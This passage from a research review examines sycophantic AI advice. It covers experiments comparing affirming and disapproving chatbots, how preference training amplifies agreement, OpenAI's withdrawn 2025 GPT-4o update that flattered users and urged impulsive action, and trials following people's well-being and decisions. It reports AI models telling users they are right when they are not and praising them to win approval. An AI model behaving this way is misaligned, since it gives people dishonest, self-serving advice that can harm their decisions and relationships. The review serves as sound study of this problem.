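| Conviction of being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
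| Intention to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In relative terms, affirmation raised people's conviction that they were right by 62%, 43% and 25% in the three experiments, and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 28%, 21% and 10%. It also raised their ratings of the responses' quality by 9% to 15%, and their intention to use the AI again by 13% in both the first experiment and the live chat. All these effects were statistically significant.

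Participants were also less likely to apologise or admit fault in letters to the other person in the conflict after affirmation (50% of letters) than after disapproval (75%). One possible reason is that the affirming model in the live chat mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages.

The ratings of competence come closest to predicting whether the advice will work, since people expect good results from an adviser they consider capable and dependable. Affirmation raised these ratings as well as those that mostly concern feelings. Participants also seemed unable to tell that the affirming model was biased. In written comments on the live chat, 7% of those who talked to it called it objective or fair, compared with 8% of those who talked to the disapproving model. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites other research in which participants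 trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased.

However, the experiments compared affirmation with disapproval, not with balanced advice. The affirming chatbot endorsed users about as often as ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 did when tested on the same conversations, but the disapproving chatbot was unrealistic because it had to find fault with everyone. Participants may therefore have rated affirmation higher partly because the criticism was unfair. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and report that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

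The live chat's measure of harm has a similar problem. The researchers chose conflicts in which either side might have a case, so a participant who felt less need to apologise may have been right. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm, because Reddit readers had already blamed the writer. None of the experiments recorded whether anyone later apologised or whether a relationship improved.

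People disliked criticism less than the results might suggest. The disapproving chatbot in the live chat told people that they had behaved badly but still scored about 5 out of 7 for quality, assuming that 0.46 points is a 9% increase. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites several studies in which systems that rarely challenged mistaken premises seemed less trustworthy.

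Tone may explain part of the preference for affirming advice. In the first experiment, the preprint estimates that a machine-like affirming reply scored 0.64 points higher for quality and 0.83 higher for intended reuse than a machine-like disapproving one. When both replies sounded like a friend, these advantages shrank to about 0.22 and 0.26, and the advantage in trust in the adviser's integrity vanished. These estimates are uncertain, and only the change in trust in integrity is reported as significant in the *Science* paper. With either tone, affirming replies left people about two points more convinced that they were right than disapproving replies did. A model that disagrees kindly may therefore keep much of the approval it would lose by being blunt, and still change the user's mind. Kindness doesn't recover all of that approval, since both live-chat models were polite and the affirming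 one still scored higher.

### From preferences to a more affirming model

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides early evidence on training from 15,000 pairs of replies for which Anthropic already had human preferences. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model predicted from these labels which reply people had preferred, with 71.3% accuracy. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also raised a reply's chance of being preferred, but no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

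Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They gave it 266 common misconceptions, each with a persuasive reply that agreed with the user and a truthful reply that corrected them. The preference model rated agreement above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction higher than agreement if the correction explained why the user was wrong, but for the hardest misconceptions it still rated agreement higher 45% of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably on harder subjects. Explaining a correction, like using a friendly tone, seems to make disagreement easier to accept.

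Training had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies reduced two kinds of sycophancy about facts.

Advice is harder to study than facts because there may be no correct answer to compare it with. For the ELEPHANT benchmark, Cheng and colleagues found 1,404 requests for personal advice in three collections of preference data. The replies that raters preferred contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones. The preferred replies were no more likely to accept the user's framing, so raters did not favour every form of social sycophancy.

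Researchers at Meta have since challenged the idea that human preferences are to blame. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) scored replies in three large datasets on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and separately judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has ratings from people in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

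The two datasets differ in a way that matters for personal advice but doesn't show up in the averages. When users made invalid claims about morals or other people, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Voters in Chatbot Arena judge replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes ratings more sycophantic, because people who hold a mistaken belief will prefer replies that agree with it. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't confirm the conjecture. If the conjecture is right, it applies directly to thumbs-up clicks, which come from the person who asked.

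Even a weak preference can change a model a lot. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised version of RLHF in which training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(β*r*) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. *r* is the reply's score from the preference model, and β measures how strongly training favours high scores.

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose half of a model's replies to people who want to resign are encouraging, and raters prefer an encouraging reply to a cautious one 55% of the time. By the formula for preference models, encouraging replies then score 0.2 points higher. If β is 5, training multiplies the odds of encouragement by e^(5 × 0.2), or about 2.7, which raises the share of encouraging replies from 50% to 73%. If β is 10, the share rises to 88%.

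A few excellent cautious replies could reverse this. Suppose raters prefer encouraging replies 55% of the time over nine in ten cautious replies, but only 5% of the time over the tenth, which is unusually perceptive. The cautious replies then score about 0.11 points higher on average, because encouraging replies lose heavily to the perceptive ones and only narrowly beat the rest. Training would make encouragement rarer, even though raters slightly preferred it to most cautious replies.

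Shapira and colleagues tested how often agreement scores higher than correction, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available preference models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. They propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. To apply this penalty to personal advice, a developer would first have to know when affirmation is unwarranted, which is hard to determine.

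Measuring the same model before and after each stage of training would be more direct. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports ELEPHANT scores for every released checkpoint, or saved version, from three training pipelines. But the earliest versions had learned only to continue text, and just 15–48% of their replies were coherent and addressed the user's situation. The rate of affirmation in those replies is therefore weak evidence of how the model would have advised people.

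Sycophancy can also come from other parts of the process, so a developer who stopped using human ratings would not necessarily get a frank adviser. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge instead of human raters. When the judge's criteria stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than when the criteria played those values down. Across 14 already trained models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

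### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known case of this problem in a released product is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

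OpenAI attributes only part of the increase in sycophancy to the added reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because that feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the causes.

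User approval also affected the decision to release the model. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. A trial that measures approval is a poor check on a model trained partly to win approval, because any fault that users enjoy will raise the model's scores in both training and the trial.

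User feedback can still be informative despite this episode. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and it lists user feedback among the signals it was watching the weekend it recognised the problem.

### What a rating does measure

Users often notice faults that an AI judge would miss. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, studied 1,000 real conversations in which users had complained about or corrected a reply. They asked models to improve each reply with and without the user's comment. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it. For a smaller Qwen model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

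A stronger Gemini model then compared the two revisions. When only the revision based on the user's comment had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it in 34% of cases if Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions and 54% if Qwen had. It is difficult to decide what counts as a fix in real conversations, and the automatic labels agreed only weakly with a human check. But in a cleaner test, where the researchers had planted the errors themselves, the judge still failed to choose the only corrected answer from Gemini 3 Flash in 45% of cases.

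These comments were written corrections, which contain much more information than a thumbs-down. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also removed praise and any comment that applied only to one user, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. Much feedback on personal advice applies only to one user, such as a woman's reply that she can't move out before June because of her lease. Developers who replace users with an AI grader may lose such corrections along with the bias towards flattery.

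Users' vanity alone can't explain the high ratings for AI advice. The raters in *When AI Gives Advice* judged replies to someone else's problem, so the replies did not flatter them. They still rated GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the top-voted Reddit comments for likely effectiveness, clarity, support and fit with the asker's situation. GPT-5's replies seemed slightly less sycophantic than GPT-4o's but scored slightly lower on almost everything else, so reducing sycophancy did not by itself make the advice better in the raters' view.

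A second experiment in the same paper suggests that thoroughness matters a great deal. The researchers had an AI model make small edits to improve the top Reddit comments while keeping the writer's voice and main message. The average length rose from 113 words to 317, and a new group of 49 raters ranked these versions best overall. When the model followed experts' suggestions and kept the comments to about 120 words, raters ranked those versions last. The longer versions may have been more useful, or raters may have taken length as a sign of effort.

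Together, these findings suggest that a rating mainly measures whether a reply is clear and thorough, answers the user's question, and makes the user feel understood. These qualities are useful because people are more likely to follow advice they understand, and someone who feels judged may stop describing the problem before getting to the important part. A rating can also reveal mistakes about the user's circumstances that only the user could detect.

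But two replies can be equally good in all these respects and recommend different things. The would-be baker could get one clear, kind and detailed plan for resigning now and another for starting with a weekend market stall. If both replies deserved and received the same rating, the ratings would give a developer no reason to prefer the market stall, although by the earlier figures it is worth 16.25 to the baker and resigning is worth 9.

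## What follow-up studies of AI advice have found

Researchers have to follow up with the people who received advice to find out which of two equally clear and kind recommendations was better. Two randomised trials have followed up on personal advice from general-purpose chatbots, one after a single conversation and the other over three weeks of repeated conversations. Other studies have followed people who used AI for career planning, companionship or well-being exercises.

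### One conversation, followed up after two to three weeks

In July 2025, Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited a sample of 2,302 adults that broadly matched the UK population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they often had difficulty sleeping or thought they had chosen the wrong career. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to a 20-minute conversation with one of nine versions of GPT-4o.

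Eight versions discussed a personal problem. They covered every combination of three choices:

- Safety: the chatbot had either detailed instructions on good professional practice, such as checking for reasons why a suggestion might not suit the user, or only a short reminder to keep the user safe.
- Type of advice: it had instructions either to recommend specific steps or to talk like a good friend and give any advice that might help.
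- Personal information: it either could or could not see the participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers.

As a control, the ninth version talked about the participant's hobbies or interests, which let the researchers separate the effect of discussing a problem from that of chatting with a friendly AI.

Two to three weeks later, 2,190 participants (95%) completed a second survey. To encourage them to return, the researchers paid at least £12 an hour for the first session and £18 for the second. Among those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The hobby group's figure is high because its chatbot also gave advice, about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. The 16-point difference is therefore between people given advice about a problem and people given lighter suggestions, such as a new board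 game to try.

Access to personal information raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The other two choices made no reliable difference. People who said right after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were much more likely to report doing so later.

### Following advice when more is at stake

More than 60% of participants followed advice even when the stakes were high. To measure stakes, the researchers had AI graders judge the most important suggestion in each conversation by how much it could change the person's life, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take, then combined the three judgements into one score. Participants with very severe problems followed advice least often, at 62%, and those with problems of moderate severity followed it most often.

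Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users did not adjust their reliance to the stakes, but the evidence for this is weaker than the percentages suggest. Most participants brought fairly minor problems, so the trial provides little information about decisions such as divorce. The estimates also showed participants following advice slightly less often when the stakes were higher, although the data were consistent with no trend. Participants reported whether they had followed the advice only as a yes or no, so someone advised to change careers might have said yes after updating a CV.

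Whether a 60% rate of following the advice is too high depends on how good the advice was. Everyone should follow high-stakes advice to see a doctor about chest pain, for example. The trial could assess the quality of its advice only by having experts and AI models judge the text.

The researchers also had an AI model grade the chatbot's replies for sycophancy. The overall score was not reliably linked to whether people followed the advice. When the researchers later examined five kinds of sycophancy separately, they found that people followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them or had written replies mainly to win their approval. This analysis was exploratory, and participants were not assigned to receive more or less flattery, so the link may not be causal. For example, a user who is already excited about a plan may draw more compliments from the chatbot and also be more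 likely to act.

### Well-being in the UK trial

The researchers measured well-being before the conversation, straight after it and at follow-up. They combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life into a single score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group. By follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 points, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher.

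The early difference is between people who got advice and people who chatted about hobbies, so it does not mean that advice left people feeling worse than before they asked. Luettgau and colleagues think the hobby chats gave people a temporary lift. By the follow-up, well-being in both groups was roughly back to where it started.

Personalised advice did slightly better than other advice, by 0.05 points at follow-up, but no better than the hobby chat. The researchers also checked whether some participants had got worse even though the averages were similar. In every condition, about 6–8% of participants had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at follow-up, so discussing a problem did not appear to increase that risk.

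At follow-up, participants also answered "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" Average answers were about the same in the advice and hobby groups. In both groups, people who had followed the advice gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not. But participants chose whether to follow the advice, so this comparison doesn't show that following it helped.

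These results are less discouraging than the paper's title, which says AI advice "does not improve" well-being. The trial had no group that went without a conversation, so it can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped a little or neither did. The well-being score was also very broad, with 90 questions. Someone who took advice to stop drinking coffee in the evening might sleep better without much change in a score that also covers their job and friendships. The trial is good evidence against a large general benefit, but it does not show that the individual suggestions were useless.

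### A filter that removed harmful replies

A second model checked each of GPT-4o's replies before participants saw it, and had GPT-4o write a new one if the first seemed harmful. The researchers later reviewed the blocked replies by hand and judged that 0.09% of all replies had contained potentially harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 participants, or about 1%, would have seen at least one such reply. Detailed safety instructions did not measurably reduce the number.

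To train the filter, the researchers had doctors, therapists, career coaches and other professionals rate thousands of examples of advice from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). They often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.35 for medical advice, 0.25 for careers, 0.23 for relationships and 0.11 for mental health. The researchers left out the least consistent raters and the most disputed examples. The finished filter was 96% accurate at telling safe from harmful advice, but that test also excluded examples in the middle of the scale.

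The low agreement suggests that expert review may not be able to replace information about outcomes. Experts can catch plainly dangerous advice, which was rare here, but they disagreed about how harmful much of the rest might be.

### What people want from AI and from friends

The UK trial did not vary sycophancy, so it can't show what sycophancy does. Ibrahim and colleagues varied it in experiments on American adults between January and April 2026. Their five main studies had 3,075 participants. Four compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o with a neutral one, whose replies went through a second step that removed any remaining affirmation.

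In the first study, 228 people described a situation they wanted advice on, then rated how much they would value different kinds of support from either an AI system or someone close to them. They wanted much more emotional support and recognition of their strengths from people than from AI, but valued practical information about equally from both.

The second study, with 391 people, compared what the two chatbots provided. Participants rated the sycophantic version higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations), for recognition (0.73) and for making them feel certain about what to do (0.39). Sycophancy thus made the chatbot better at providing what people said they mainly wanted from friends and family, but ratings for practical information did not differ significantly.

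In the third study, 592 people talked to one of the chatbots and then imagined discussing the same situation with a friend, partner or relative. After the sycophantic version, they expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (0.26). If people act on that feeling, a chatbot's affirmation could keep them from hearing objections from people they know. The would-be baker, for example, might not raise the subject with a partner who might have pointed out the mortgage.

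### Three weeks of affirming, neutral or challenging advice

The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to the sycophantic chatbot, the neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their reasoning, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had four conversations a week, each with at least seven exchanges. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations.

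Participants chose topics from a list of 16, which the researchers had built around possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. This makes the trial a better test of undeserved affirmation than one in which many users have sensible plans, but it also means the results may overstate how much sycophancy matters in everyday use.

The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group.

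| Measure | Result for the sycophantic group |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness of each conversation | Higher |
| Feeling better after each conversation | Higher |
| Intention to act on the advice | Higher |
| Feeling understood by the AI | Higher, and the difference grew |
| Certainty about their own view | No significant difference |
| Preference for advice from close people over AI | Smaller by 0.37 points out of 7 |
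| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
| Intellectual humility (accepting that one might be wrong) | No significant difference |
| General emotional well-being | No significant difference |

Participants' immediate reactions favoured the sycophantic chatbot on almost every measure. In the weekly surveys, none of the broader measures of their lives favoured it, and participants who used it were less satisfied with other people. A developer who saw only the ratings after each conversation would have chosen the sycophantic version without seeing this reason to hesitate.

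People who used the sycophantic chatbot reported lower social satisfaction than those who used the neutral one, by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 standard deviations. The researchers had preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure. They asked about it only in the surveys between the first and the last, which the group without a chatbot didn't take. The trial therefore can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot made people less satisfied or the neutral one made them more satisfied.

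Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot changed the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI, while the gap in the sycophantic group was only 0.13 points. This smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in social satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary the gap separately, so something else may have caused both the smaller gap and the difference in satisfaction.

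The content of the advice may also matter. The researchers found that the sycophantic chatbot gave advice that was more focused on the user and less considerate of others than the other two versions did. Its users were also more inclined to act on the advice. If they did, some of the harm may have fallen on friends and relatives outside the trial. The weekly surveys asked about actions users took based on the advice, but the paper's main results cover only their intention to act.

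The effects were no larger among participants who seemed vulnerable because they had weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or greater initial trust in AI. Three weeks is too short to tell whether the effects would grow, level off or fade once the novelty wore off.

### Blame and the choice of chatbot

People who are told they were right in a quarrel might think less of the other person, which could explain why they became less satisfied with their relationships. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in another study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than users of the neutral one did, and they were just as willing to consider that person's perspective.

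This seems to conflict with the experiments in *Science* described earlier, in which affirmation left people less willing to repair the relationship. But those experiments had no neutral condition, and much of the difference may have arisen because disapproval made people doubt themselves. The two papers also measured different things, and someone can feel less need to apologise without placing more blame on the other person. To show how much harm comes from affirmation itself, an experiment would need to compare affirming, neutral and disapproving replies and measure both blame and willingness to apologise.

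In the fifth main study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, unlabelled and in random order, then chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were especially likely to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say their favourite gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.

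The choice between chatbots also measures approval before the outcome, since participants exchanged only three messages with each version and had no chance to try any advice. Still, the result suggests that letting users choose a style would not by itself protect them from sycophancy. But 45.4% chose one of the other two versions, so the preference was far from universal.

### A trial of career planning

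Another trial focused more closely on career decisions. Over four days, young adults chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy for dealing with it, planned three steps, and imagined their future. Half did this in conversation with GPT-4o, and the others answered nearly the same questions on a written form. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's results and analyses all 17,930 messages from the conversations.

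The researchers ran the trial first with 165 students and then with 277 people from across the United States, of whom 224 finished. In the larger sample, people who had talked to the chatbot ended up less committed to a career and more doubtful than those who had used the form, and they reported less sense of purpose in life. These standardised differences were small, at 0.08 or less. A month later, the chatbot group was exploring a wider range of careers.

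Sycophancy does not seem to explain the difference. In the larger study, people who received more praise from the chatbot did not have different outcomes from those who received less. The chatbot was instructed to avoid being overly agreeable and to ask gently challenging questions, but it praised or reassured people in 51.7% of its messages and challenged them in 1.2%. Since almost everyone received a lot of praise and hardly any challenge, the data could not show what effect a franker chatbot would have had.

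Pressure to decide was a better predictor. Those whom the chatbot pressed most often had the most doubt at the end. In one exchange, the chatbot asked whether the participant would rather ask people for advice or apply widely for jobs. The participant wanted to combine the two, and the chatbot asked again which one they would try first. On the written form, participants had to enter each decision only once. The finding is based on 107 people, and doubt may have led to the pressure instead, because a hesitant person gives the chatbot more occasions to ask again.

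It is also unclear which group did better, because the surveys recorded attitudes towards careers and did not follow people into jobs. A person who realises they would hate being a lawyer becomes less committed and more doubtful, but may be better off. A developer who used commitment to measure good advice would reward a chatbot for strengthening bad plans as well as good ones.

### Longer use for emotional support and company

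Other studies have followed people for a month or more, but they examined support or companionship instead of advice. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study of 981 people. Participants talked to an AI model for five minutes a day about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. When the conversations became personal, people's preference for discussing such matters shifted from humans towards AI.

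Ibrahim and colleagues had found a similar shift when they compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. The newer result suggests that regular personal conversation can produce some of this shift even when the chatbot isn't instructed to flatter. The shift is not necessarily harmful, since it may be reasonable to return to something that helped, but it gives developers another reason not to treat return visits as a sign of quality.

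In two shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues, participants said whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with a person or an AI model, and the researchers then assigned them a partner at random. Only those who had chosen AI rated its support as better than a human's. Yet talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, including those who had originally asked for a person and didn't rate the AI's support as better.

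Another trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), varied how strongly an AI model sought a relationship with the user over 20 daily sessions. Ibrahim and colleagues cite this trial and the UK trial as consistent with their own finding of no difference in emotional well-being. In trials lasting only a few weeks, a chatbot's manner seems to affect how people feel about the chatbot more readily than how they feel in general.

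*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people for much longer. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and contacted them again about a year later. Continued use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. But users were not assigned to the service, and people whose lives were already getting worse may have turned to it more. Only 439 people (37%) answered the second survey, compared with 95% in the UK trial. The researchers corrected statistically for the missing people, but the correction depends on assumptions about why they left. Long follow-ups are the most useful for judging major decisions, but they are also likely to lose the most people.

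### Apps designed to improve well-being

Some trials of specialised apps have found benefits where the UK trial found none. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot asks how users feel and suggests short exercises, such as writing down three good things, complimenting someone or taking a mindful walk. They randomly assigned 486 American students to the app or a waiting list.

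After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the others, by 0.33 standard deviations. They also became less lonely and felt a greater sense of belonging. Depression, anxiety, stress and confidence in their studies did not change significantly.

The Flourish and UK trials had different results partly because they used different comparison groups. In the Flourish trial, the students on the waiting list got nothing, so the benefit may include the effect of attention or of expecting to feel better. The UK comparison group had a pleasant conversation with a chatbot. If the UK researchers had used a waiting list, they might have found a small benefit too, at least straight after the conversation. Two of the Flourish researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third holds shares in it, although researchers without a financial interest collected the data.

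The apps also have an easier task than a general chatbot, which has to respond to whatever the user asks, including whether to leave a husband or turn down a promotion. The designers of Flourish could choose exercises that earlier research supported and that would do little harm to anyone they didn't suit. A well-being questionnaire is a sensible test of an app that promises well-being, but a poor test of advice to take a promotion, which might be right even if it means a stressful year.

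Trials with stronger comparison groups also don't assess the quality of users' decisions. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* describes a six-week trial that compared an AI therapy app with a digital workbook in 540 adults with raised anxiety or depression scores. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. The main outcomes in these trials were symptoms, well-being and how much people used the app, which can help someone choose a treatment.

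### Whether particular decisions went better

None of these studies compared the outcomes of a particular decision, such as resigning or ending a relationship, after affirming advice and after neutral advice. Luettgau and colleagues asked people whether they had followed the advice and whether it made them feel better, but did not vary how affirming the advice was. Ibrahim and colleagues did vary this, but their main results concern feelings, preferences and intentions. The career trial dealt with one kind of decision, but both groups received the same questions and neither received neutral advice from an AI model.

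Average results can't show how advice affected different people. Suppose that affirmation leads some people to leave jobs that were making them ill and others to leave jobs they later miss. If the gains and losses cancelled out, a trial would find no effect on average well-being even though the advice had changed many lives. To find such effects, researchers would have to group people by the decision they faced and record what each person did.

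Such a trial would need to be large, because most people do not change their decision after one conversation. Suppose affirming advice leads an extra 10 people in every 100 to resign, and resigning raises their chance of regret by 20 percentage points. The rate of regret would then differ between the groups by only 0.10 × 20 = 2 points, for example 30% instead of 28%. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 8,000 people in each group, all considering resignation, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The three-week trial had 1,364 people in four groups, discussing 16 topics.

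It would also be hard to justify giving deliberately one-sided encouragement to people about to make an irreversible decision. Luettgau and colleagues considered it ethically very difficult even to vary how serious the problems in their trial were. A more acceptable trial could compare two versions of a chatbot that the developer already considers safe, one of which disagrees somewhat more readily than the other. These versions would differ less, so the trial would have to be even larger.

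Large trials can measure what happens in people's lives, as research on unemployment shows. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (Crépon, Frot and Gaillac, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with the French public employment service. The researchers identified a large group of job seekers who were too pessimistic and whose main difficulties were low effort and low aspirations. A motivational programme made these people search harder and hold out for higher wages, and improved their employment outcomes. The programme did not use a chatbot to give affirming or neutral advice. But its success is a reason not to assume that neutral advice would always lead to better decisions, since some people underestimate their chances and do better with encouragement.

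## Whether a later result can be credited to the advice

A woman asks a chatbot whether to resign, resigns, and feels much happier a year later. The advice may have helped her, but she may have been about to resign anyway. She might also have become just as happy by staying, for instance if her difficult manager had left that spring.

The effect of advice on a person is the outcome with the advice minus the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened with different advice or none. If the woman rates her life at 8 out of 10 and would have rated it at 7 without the conversation, the effect is 1 point. Nobody can observe the 7, and she can't tell us what it would have been, however honest she is, because she has lived through only one version of the year. The effect also depends on the alternative, so the same advice may have a positive effect compared with no advice and a negative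 one compared with what her sister would have said.

Researchers can still estimate the average effect of the advice on many people if they can find a comparison group whose results show what would have happened without it.

### Comparing people who followed the advice with people who did not

A developer can most easily compare users who followed the advice with users who ignored it, but these users differ in ways that affect their lives whatever the advice was. In the UK trial, Luettgau and colleagues found that by the second survey, followers' well-being had improved by 0.11 points more than non-followers', but the gap was 0.17 points in the group that had only discussed hobbies. They suggest that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Some participants may also have reported following the advice and feeling better because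 they thought the researchers expected it.

Many users have decided before they ask. If a man has already signed the lease on his bakery when a model encourages him to quit his job, the model deserves neither credit nor blame for how the bakery does. A survey would still count him as someone who followed the advice. An affirming model will have many users like him, because it tends to recommend what they were going to do anyway.

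People also tend to ask for help when things are going unusually badly. Someone who writes to a chatbot after the worst quarrel of the year will probably be calmer a month later, so almost any advice will look effective in a before-and-after comparison.

Cause and effect can also run in both directions. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a user who becomes more isolated while using an AI assistant. The assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the user may be turning to it because they are isolated, or both. Events unrelated to the assistant, such as a friend moving away, can produce the same pattern.

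Finally, people with bad results may be less likely to answer a survey. Suppose 100 people resign on a model's advice, and half of them regret it. If 80% of the satisfied people respond but only 40% of the others do, the developer hears from 40 satisfied people and 20 who regret resigning. The developer then concludes that two-thirds of the resignations went well. The bias could also run the other way if angry users are keener to reply. The developer can't tell which without information about the people who didn't answer.

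### Choosing the advice at random

A randomised trial deals with several of these problems. Suppose a developer randomly assigns undecided users to receive either encouragement to resign or a suggestion to wait. With enough users, the two groups will be about equally motivated, equally likely to have made up their minds and equally exposed to recessions and bad managers. Any difference in their average results must come from the recommendation or from chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance would usually produce.

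People decide whether to answer a survey after receiving the advice, so randomisation does not prevent missing replies. If encouragement changes who replies, the respondents in the two groups are no longer alike.

Such a trial measures the average effect of being given the advice, including on people who ignored it. The effect of following the advice is usually larger. In the bakery example, resigning is worth 9 more than staying on average. If encouragement leads an extra 10 people in every 100 to resign at the same odds, those 10 gain an average of 9 each, but the average effect across all 100 is 0.10 × 9 = 0.9.

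Researchers can calculate the second figure from the first by dividing the difference in average results by the difference in the share of people who resigned, which gives 0.9 / 0.10 = 9. They can't get it by comparing those who resigned with those who stayed, because people chose whether to resign.

This division works only if the advice affects results solely by changing the decision, which is doubtful with a chatbot. A kind conversation may cheer someone up even if they stay in their job, or may help them resign on better terms. A developer choosing between two versions of a model can avoid the problem by measuring the effect of being given the advice, because the developer controls what the model recommends but not what users do. That measure doesn't answer the question of someone wondering whether to resign, who needs to know the effect of resigning.

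### Levitt's coin-toss study

In January 2013 the economist Steven Levitt opened a website where undecided people could toss a virtual coin (*Heads or Tails*, Levitt 2020). Users picked a question such as "Should I quit my job?", rated their happiness and estimated how likely they were to make the change. About 30% also named a friend or relative whom Levitt could survey. Heads usually meant making the change within two months, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least that long. Levitt sent surveys after two months and six months.

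The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses in about a year. Levitt had outside raters judge how important each question was. By their ratings, 8,026 tosses concerned important decisions, including 2,186 about quitting a job, 1,686 about breaking up and 893 about starting a business. Most of the rest concerned smaller matters, such as diets and tattoos.

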